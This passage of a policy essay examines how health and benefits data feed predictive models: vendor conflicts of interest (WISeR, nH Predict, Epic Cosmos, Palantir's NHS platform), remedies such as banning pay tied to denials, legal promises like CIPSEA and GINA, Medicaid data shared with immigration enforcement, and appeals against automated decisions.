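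In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. The plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court could ask whether UnitedHealthcare had followed them. In a commentary from late September, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, Potter (2026) reports that the company has since had to hand over internal information. No court has yet decided whether the tool or a person ended anyone's care.

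### Epic's Cosmos

Epic sells the records system that many large American hospitals use. Hospitals that contribute de-identified records to Cosmos, Epic's research database, can study the records other hospitals contribute. In August 2025, researchers from Epic, Microsoft and Yale described a family of models called Comet, trained on the records of 118 million Cosmos patients. Comet works much like Foresight in England. In the researchers' tests, it generally matched or beat models built for a single task.

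The conflict here comes from Epic's control of the data and the models, not from refusals. Epic earns its money by selling software to hospitals, and clinicians decide on the care and can ignore a prediction. Epic also runs the database, trains the models and sells the screens on which predictions would appear. A hospital that doubted a model would find it hard to compare it with a rival's, because no rival has the same data.

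An older Epic model, separate from Comet, shows why a vendor's own accuracy figures are not enough. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the tool rated the first as higher risk 63% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the tool to the hospital as a customer would.

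Hospitals agree to take part in Cosmos, and American law doesn't require them to ask their patients. A hospital may still use a Comet prediction on the same people later. Defenders of Cosmos can say, with some force, that its size helps patients with rare conditions and that nobody's bill or benefits depend on Epic's predictions.

### Palantir and the NHS

Palantir supplies the software for the NHS's Federated Data Platform, which brings together information that hospitals hold in separate systems. *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) puts the contract at £330 million and reports that the government will review it before February 2027, when the government has an option to end it. Palantir has an ordinary commercial conflict of interest, since it gains if the NHS keeps the platform and puts more data on it, but its pay doesn't depend on refusing anyone care.

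The platform gives NHS staff information they use to run services, and it isn't known to be a trained system that judges patients. Its supporters say this works. An unpublished internal NHS England report found that delays for long-stay patients fell by about 14–15% at hospitals using Optica, a discharge planning tool on the platform, and rose by about 3% elsewhere. The Health Foundation, a research charity, had found no noticeable improvement, and NHS England replied that the charity had counted too many short stays. The NHS England report doesn't show that Optica caused the difference.

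In its impact assessment of how the programme would use personal data, NHS England stated that only NHS staff with a legitimate need could see identifiable information. The National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on patient data, reviewed the assessment together with the Information Commissioner's Office. In June 2026, the Guardian said she had since learned from press reports, which the programme then confirmed, that some contractors' staff could see the information too.

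In July NHS England admitted that the assessment "contained an error in how it described supplier access to data" and apologised. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) confirms that Palantir's staff were among those with access. The headline suggests concealment, but NHS England calls it a mistake, and the published facts don't settle which it was. Either way, two watchdogs had reviewed the safeguards using a false description.

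The NHS doesn't ask patients whether their records may go on the platform. The Guardian explains that the platform is currently used only to support care, for which the NHS relies on implied consent, so the national opt-out doesn't apply. Tens of thousands of people have objected under data protection law instead.

### The four arrangements side by side

| | Who collects the records | Who trains a model | Who decides | How the vendor earns money | Were patients asked? |
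|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISeR | Doctors and Medicare | The companies, on data they have not made public | The companies, with a clinician for each refusal | A share of the savings from refusals | No |
| nH Predict | naviHealth, through its work with care providers | naviHealth | Disputed in court | Its parent's insurance business saves on shorter stays | No request for consent is known |
| Epic Cosmos | Hospitals that use Epic | Epic, with Microsoft and Yale | Clinicians | Software fees | Hospitals agreed; the law doesn't require asking patients |
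| Palantir's NHS platform | NHS organisations | No training of a model that judges patients is known | NHS staff | A £330 million contract | No |

Of the four cases, nH Predict comes closest to one in which the same company collects the data, trains the system and makes the decision, while the company's owner gains from refusals. If the families are right about how UnitedHealthcare used it, patients could protect themselves only by appealing, which almost none of them did.

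### Four remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it changes the least. CMS already publishes its payment formula, and it requires the companies to disclose their financial interests and show that their ownership creates no clear conflict. Those rules cover interests outside the contract, such as shares in a clinic. The contract itself pays the company for refusals, and disclosing that payment would not change the average of $920 the company receives for refusing needed care.

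Separating data collection from decision-making would stop a vendor from training on its own refusals and from holding all the evidence about its mistakes. One body could keep the records and measure the results, while another reviewed requests and saw only the data needed for each one. This would help most in a case like nH Predict. It would do little about WISeR's payments, which would reward refusals even if the companies kept no records. Separation would also make it harder for the company reviewing requests to learn from its errors, because it would never see what happened to patients.

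A ban on pay tied to denials would directly address the incentive to deny. CMS already uses an alternative, as GAO notes, by paying its ordinary Medicare contractors for what their reviews cost. Morgan Lewis' *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025) compares WISeR with an earlier programme that also tied auditors' pay to what they saved. Doctors criticised that programme for aggressive denials, and the law firm warns that the new companies could become "modern-day bounty hunters".

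CMS could object that a reviewer on a flat fee has no reason to look hard for waste and might approve everything to save time. It could address this by paying for accuracy. Independent clinicians would review a random sample of approvals and refusals without knowing the company's answer, and each wrong approval would cost the company as much as a wrong refusal. The ban would also have to cover indirect rewards. If CMS renewed only the contracts of companies that refused a lot, companies would soon learn to refuse more.

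Outside audits help patients who don't appeal. Suppose auditors recheck one in five of the refusals that still stand after appeals, and recognise every wrong one. The chance that a wrongful refusal is discovered rises from 8% to 26.4%, because the audits catch 20% of the remaining 92%, or 18.4%. The average gain falls from $920 to $736, and the penalty needed to cancel it falls from $11,500 to about $2,800, which is much easier to write into a contract.

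| Remedy | Average gain from refusing needed care | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | $920 | The whole incentive |
| Separating collection from decision | $920 | The incentive, though someone else can measure the errors |
| Equal pay for approvals and refusals | $0 | Haste, and pressure to win the next contract |
| Auditing one in five refusals | $736 before any penalty | Refusals the auditors don't check |

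The ban should come first because it removes the gain instead of trying to catch each case. Audits are still necessary because the choice of label or biased training data can cause wrongful refusals even when nobody is paid for them. The auditors would need access to patients' records and outcomes, and someone other than the vendor should choose and pay them. A duty of loyalty to patients, like a trustee's, would support the ban.

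### What disclosure does to consent

Disclosure matters more for the validity of consent than for the vendor's behaviour. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor developed a valuable cell line from the tissue of his patient, John Moore, without disclosing his own financial interest. California's Supreme Court held that a doctor seeking consent must disclose research and financial interests that could affect his medical judgement. The ruling covers doctors, but its reasoning also fits any vendor that asks for records. If Joan would have answered differently had she known that the company earned money by cutting her hours, a form that didn't tell her this left out something that mattered to her decision.

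Telling her would fix only that defect. She still wouldn't be free to refuse if refusing meant losing care, and under Manson and O'Neill's account of consent as a waiver, she would keep her claim to a fair award.

Disclosure can even make advice worse. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, published in 2005, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the estimate was too high. They suggested about $20 on average when they didn't have to disclose this, and about $24 when they did. The estimators allowed for the bias, but not enough, so their own guesses rose from about $17 to $18. The researchers suggested that advisers who had given a warning felt freer to exaggerate.

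A laboratory game about coins is very unlike a care assessment, and a company under audit might behave differently. But Joan would be in a weaker position than the estimators, who could ignore the advice. She can't set her own hours, so a warning about the company's pay is useful to her only if she can refuse without losing care or ask someone else to decide.

An inaccurate disclosure is in one respect worse than none, because people rely on it. Anyone who read NHS England's assessment and decided not to object to the platform believed that only NHS staff could see identifiable records. The July correction informed them from then on, but it couldn't make their earlier decision an informed one. WISeR involved no patient consent, so disclosure could not make consent better informed. Doctors, journalists and members of Congress can use the published formula to argue about the payments, but a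 patient waiting for an injection can do nothing with it except appeal.

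## Can a promise not to use the data against contributors do what consent cannot?

A law can forbid the use that people fear, whether or not anyone asked their permission. This protects both patients who never open the letter about their data and claimants who aren't in a position to refuse. American law has three established promises of this kind.

### Three legal promises

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) covers information that federal agencies collect only for statistics, under a pledge of confidentiality. *Title 44* of the U.S. Code (2022) allows staff to use the answers to describe or estimate the characteristics of groups. They may not use them in identifiable form for anything that affects the "rights, privileges, or benefits" of a particular respondent, which rules out police work and benefit decisions. An official who knowingly and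 wilfully discloses the information to someone not entitled to it faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. A separate law covers the census. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*, nobody can use a person's census return as evidence in a court or administrative case without that person's consent.

Certificates of confidentiality, which protect research participants' information from disclosure, began in 1970 with studies of drug use, whose participants were admitting to crimes. In 1973 New York's highest court let the director of a methadone programme withhold patients' photographs from a murder investigation under an early version of the law. Since 2017, research funded by the National Institutes of Health has received a certificate automatically if it collects identifiable, sensitive information. The researchers must refuse to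 disclose that information in legal proceedings unless the participant agrees, although they may still have to report matters such as child abuse. The statute sets no specific penalty for violations, so enforcement depends on researchers who resist subpoenas, courts that back them and funders who can withdraw grants.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) of 2008 restricts decisions based on genetic information rather than its disclosure. Health insurers can't use genetic tests or family history to set premiums or refuse cover, and employers with at least 15 staff can't use them in decisions about hiring, dismissal or promotion. Federal regulators enforce the act, and workers can sue. In 2015 a jury awarded about $2.2 million to two warehouse workers whose employer had demanded cheek swabs to find out who was leaving faeces in the building. But GINA doesn't cover life, disability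 or long-term care insurance.

| | What it protects | What it forbids | Who enforces it | Can the person waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPSEA | Answers given for statistics | Acting on an identifiable respondent | Prosecutors | Yes, if the agency's head also approves |
| Certificate of confidentiality | Identifiable research data | Disclosure in legal proceedings | Researchers, courts and funders | Yes |
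| GINA | Genetic tests and family history | Use in health insurance and employment decisions | Regulators and workers who sue | No, an insurer can't raise a premium even with permission |

Because people can't waive GINA's ban on use, healthy applicants gain nothing by volunteering good test results, which prevents the unravelling that Peppet described.

### A rule learned from everyone

Suppose a government statistics office surveys the 1,000 clients of Joan's care agency and promises never to use their answers against them. Clients awarded 40 hours a week, including Joan, report using 34 on average. The office publishes that average without naming anybody, and the agency cuts every 40-hour award to 34. The office has kept its promise to Joan, because nobody looked at her answers when setting her hours, but she has lost six hours a week to a rule that she and the other clients helped to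 produce.

CIPSEA permits this kind of analysis. It defines a statistical purpose as analysing groups, and includes developing methods and resources that support such analysis. It is less clear whether an office could train a model on survey answers knowing that an agency will use the model to score individuals. Wood (2026), in *The (Real and Imagined) Bounds of Statistical Purpose*, points out that "statistical purpose" has no established definition and that organisations interpret it differently.

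Certificates leave the same gap, since researchers may publish a risk formula learned from protected records. GINA narrows the gap only where the formula needs genetic information about the person being judged. If geneticists discover that an ordinary blood test predicts a disease almost as well as a gene does, a life insurer can use the blood test.

Counts of people can be dangerous even without names. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in areas as small as a city block, which helped it plan their removal from the West Coast.

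The promise would close the gap only if it covered the model as well as the record. The agency could promise not to use any model trained on the survey to reduce anyone's hours. That would protect Joan from the six-hour cut but also prevent the agency from moving hours to someone who needed them more. A promise to keep total hours fixed would allow such transfers and still stop the agency from using the survey to save money.

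None of the three laws would normally cover the assessments already in Joan's file. The agency collected them to decide her care, so it can't sensibly promise never to use them in a decision about her. It could promise not to share them with fraud investigators or other agencies, much as Allegheny County has pledged to keep Hello Baby separate from child protection investigations.

### Why people hold back

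Economists who studied Soviet factories noticed that managers often produced less than they could. A factory with a target of 100 tonnes might be able to make 120. If it did, the manager would earn a bonus once, but planners would then raise the target to 120 for good, so making 102 was safer. In what economists call the ratchet effect, people hide what they can do when they expect someone to use that information to set harder terms later.

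Joan faces a similar choice at her assessment. On good days she can dress herself, but if she mentions this, she may lose four hours a week, so she may describe only her bad days. Her reason to hold back is the effect on her own award, since her answer would hardly change a model trained on thousands of assessments.

A narrow promise can therefore improve the data even if it doesn't protect the group. In the confidential survey, Joan gains almost nothing by exaggerating, since one answer in 1,000 barely moves the average. But after the agency cuts everyone's hours, she and her neighbours may refuse to answer the next survey. Congress gave a related reason for passing CIPSEA, finding that declining trust in such pledges harms "both the accuracy and completeness" of statistics.

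When people withhold answers, a model can also be wrong about them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 heart patients at Ruth's hospital are depressed, and 30% of these return within 30 days, compared with 10% of the others. If half of the depressed patients hide their depression, the 900 people recorded as not depressed include 100 who are. The return rate for that group is (80 + 30)/900, or 12.2%. The hospital's nurse phones patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, so the 100 who kept quiet get no call, although their real risk is 30%.

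In an American survey from 2011 and 2012, about 12% of adults said they had withheld information from a health care provider because they worried about privacy or security. Many more patients withhold information out of embarrassment, and no promise about data would change that.

### How Medicaid's promise ended

An agency can withdraw such a promise, as happened with Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. CMS, which oversees Medicaid, used to tell applicants: "We won't use any immigration status you share with us for immigration enforcement purposes." *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes how news reports revealed in June 2025 that the administration had given immigration officials data on millions of enrollees. A month later, CMS agreed to let selected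 staff at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) search its records for names, addresses and other details to find noncitizens. Fortune (2026) puts the number of patients covered at nearly 80 million.

States sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, temporarily stopped the sharing of their data. He objected in *CA v. HHS* (2025) that the agencies had dropped a longstanding policy without considering how much this might disrupt Medicaid, or whether ICE could manage with less data. He saw nothing categorically unlawful in immigration officials getting records from a health agency. In December he let CMS share basic details, such as addresses and dates of birth, of people without lawful status in the 22 states then suing. His order didn't limit sharing in other states. The old promise was a policy, so officials could reverse it without a new law, even for people who had enrolled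 because of it.

The judge's limits didn't hold either. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that CMS sent ICE a file in January covering millions of people, including some in the country legally, and that ICE passed it to Palantir. Chhabria paused the sharing in May. CMS then sent the same file again by mistake, and after ICE had deleted it, a wider search found half a dozen users who still had copies of the January version. An ICE official said the searches showed how hard it was to be sure of finding every variation of the file. Palantir says its copy has been purged. In September Chhabria ruled that ICE can't have the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*.

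Palantir also runs ELITE, an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may deport. According to Fortune, the news site 404 Media reported that ELITE draws on Medicaid data and attaches a confidence score to each address. CMS had ruled out this use of a person's own record. It isn't publicly known whether anyone has trained a predictive model on the Medicaid files.

### Did people leave Medicaid?

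The clearest figures come from California, which opened its Medicaid programme, Medi-Cal, to all low-income residents in January 2024, regardless of immigration status. Enrolment among immigrants without legal status rose every month until July 2025, but almost 100,000 of them had left by December, according to KFF Health News' *Medi-Cal Immigrant Enrollment Is Dropping. Researchers Point to Trump's Policies*. The state mainly blamed the return of eligibility checks it had suspended during the pandemic. Two researchers replied that those checks had fully resumed by mid-2024, a year before enrolment began to fall.

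In *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*, Ong, Luebeck and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes for adults. Enrolment among adults who gained cover under the expansion, most of whom are undocumented, fell by 4.8% in the second half of 2025, compared with 2.3% for other adults in Medi-Cal.

| Part of the decline, July–December 2025 | People |
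|---|---|
| What the group would have lost at other adults' rate | 33,400 |
| Possible direct effect of ICE arrests, at most | 13,700 |
| Unexplained, and consistent with fear | 22,900 |
| Total | About 70,000 |

The last estimate could be too high, because the governor's May 2025 proposal to close the programme to new undocumented adults may also have put some people off. It could also be too low, because the group had been growing while enrolment of other adults shrank, and it might have kept growing without the raids and the data sharing. Ong and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown a cause.

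By March 2026 the number of undocumented enrollees had fallen by 244,000, or 15%, according to CHCF's *What Data Tell Us About 730,000 Californians Who Have Left Medi-Cal* (2026). The enrolment freeze that began in January 2026 must explain part of the later fall among adults. But the freeze didn't apply to children, and their enrolment still dropped by 20%. This makes fear a more plausible explanation, though the state had also made renewals harder in July 2025.

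### Did they avoid care?

The governor of Texas ordered hospitals to ask patients about their citizenship from November 2024. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that recorded visits by undocumented patients fell by 32% in ten months, from about 30,000 to 20,345 a month. Patients may decline to answer, so the hospitals' count can't distinguish people who avoided care from people who came but withheld the information. *Proof of Citizenship at the Point of Care* describes a request for citizenship documents as "a reason to leave without being seen".

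Millman (2026) reports in *As Immigration Enforcement Increased in L.A., Foreign-Born Patients Made Fewer ER Visits* that hospitals were more likely to admit the foreign-born patients who still came. Some may have waited until they were seriously ill, but the admission rate would also rise if people with minor problems stayed at home. A paediatric study described by News From The States found that missed appointments among Hispanic children in Minneapolis rose by more than 50% around the time of large raids, when families had reason to fear travelling to an appointment as well as being in the database.

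Surveys come closer to isolating worries about data. Before CMS gave public notice of its plans, 51% of immigrant adults were at least somewhat concerned that health officials or providers might share their information with immigration authorities. According to KFF, the share who had avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care for fear of drawing attention to someone's immigration status rose from 8% in 2023 to 12% in 2025, and from 27% to 46% among those likely to be undocumented. Jefferson Public Radio (2026) quoted an account of people in Oregon who were still enrolled in the state's programme but had stopped going to the doctor.

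None of this evidence can separate the effect of the data sharing from that of the raids, because both intensified in mid-2025. The best evidence that enforcement itself drives people away comes from an older programme, Secure Communities, under which the government checked fingerprints from local jails against immigration records. The government introduced it county by county, so researchers could compare counties that had it with counties that didn't yet. *Fear and the Safety Net* (Alsan and Yang, 2022) found that Hispanic-headed households of citizens became significantly less likely to use two large federal benefit programmes, even though citizens can't be deported. The working-paper version identifies the two as food assistance and income support for elderly and disabled people. The effect was smaller in cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials, so a local promise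 may have helped, though such cities differ in other ways too.

A model trained on these records would learn from the people who stayed. If frightened patients visit hospitals less, they may appear healthier than they are, much as the model that predicted costs underestimated how ill Black patients were. Researchers could correct for this if they knew who was missing, but *Data invisibility in United States national healthcare datasets* points out that the main American datasets lack direct information on immigration. Collecting it would help researchers measure the harm, but it would also create another list that immigration officials might want.

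### When the owner changes

A company's promise can be weaker than a government's, because the company can be sold. The genetic testing firm 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers, most of whom had agreed to let it use their data for research. Its privacy statement said it might transfer customers' data in a bankruptcy or sale. More than two dozen states went to court to argue that the company needed each customer's express consent to sell the data.

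The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. A non-profit set up by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder, eventually won with a bid of $305 million and promised to honour the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. The court approved the sale in June 2025. By then about 1.9 million customers had asked for deletion.

The outcome was better than many customers had feared, partly because of who won the auction. Customers could delete their data, which gave them more power than most hospital patients have, but deletion couldn't undo research that 23andMe had already finished. GINA applied to health insurers and employers whoever owned the data. A statute that restricts how data is used is safer than a privacy policy because it doesn't depend on the seller, the buyer or the judge.

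Statutes can change too. Congress suspended the census's confidentiality during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. An organisation can protect people against future lawmakers only by not keeping data that those lawmakers might ask for. It could delete the identifiable training file after testing the model, but if a patient later withdrew, it couldn't retrain the model without that patient's data. A hospital that offers withdrawal therefore has to keep the records and defend them.

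### Protection at the point of decision

Other safeguards apply when an organisation makes a decision about someone, including notice that it used a model, review by a person with authority to disagree with the model, reasons for the decision, and an appeal. These safeguards can cover general rules the model learned in training. Joan, for example, can challenge a 12-hour deduction for living with her sister, no matter whose records the model learned it from.

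A real case much like hers occurred in Arkansas. In 2016 the state began using a formula to set home care hours for disabled people, and some lost close to half their care. Assessors couldn't explain the cuts. During a lawsuit, the claimants' lawyers demanded to see how the formula worked and found that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people. The claimants' consent to any use of their data would not have revealed that error.

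The quality of human review depends on how much attention reviewers give each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that its review system sped up payment for routine procedures and didn't block care. Reviewers with time and their own information can do better. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that when a technical fault gave Allegheny County's hotline staff some wrong risk scores, the staff were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones.

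Few people appeal, but many appeals succeed. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. In plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace, HealthCare.gov, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused in-network claims that year, and insurers reversed 44% of the decisions they reconsidered.

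In the Medicare figures, appeals corrected about 306,000 refusals, while 2.8 million refusals were never appealed. If only one in ten of those was wrong, about 280,000 wrong refusals went uncorrected, nearly as many as were corrected. An agency could reduce this number by automatically reviewing every large cut and continuing the person's care until the review ends.

A successful appeal may also leave the rule in place. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly incomes by averaging their annual tax records, then demanded repayment from people whose reported earnings didn't match. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, repeatedly found that the method couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't risk a binding ruling by appealing, and it kept using the method until late 2019. A court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion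 from some 433,000 people. A tribunal that finds a rule faulty needs the power to suspend it for everyone, so that people who never appeal are protected too.

### What is left for consent

Consent couldn't have provided most of these protections. Joan can't stop the system from learning a rule about her from her neighbours' records, or bind a company that buys the agency's vendor. She also can't waive an error that nobody has found. Lawmakers and courts have to set those limits, which should apply equally to people who agreed to training and people who refused.

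People can still lift the promise by consenting. CIPSEA, certificates and the census law all let people release their own information, so someone who ignores every notice remains protected, unlike under an opt-out. If Joan's confidential survey answers showed that she needs 40 hours, she could release them for her appeal.

But an agency that can ask for a waiver may start to expect one. If claimants with helpful answers release them, assessors may draw conclusions about those who don't, as Peppet's insurer did. Joan should be able to offer her answers, but the agency should not be allowed to ask for them or hold her silence against her. Where an organisation controls something people need, GINA's stricter approach is safer, because it bans the use even if they sign a waiver.
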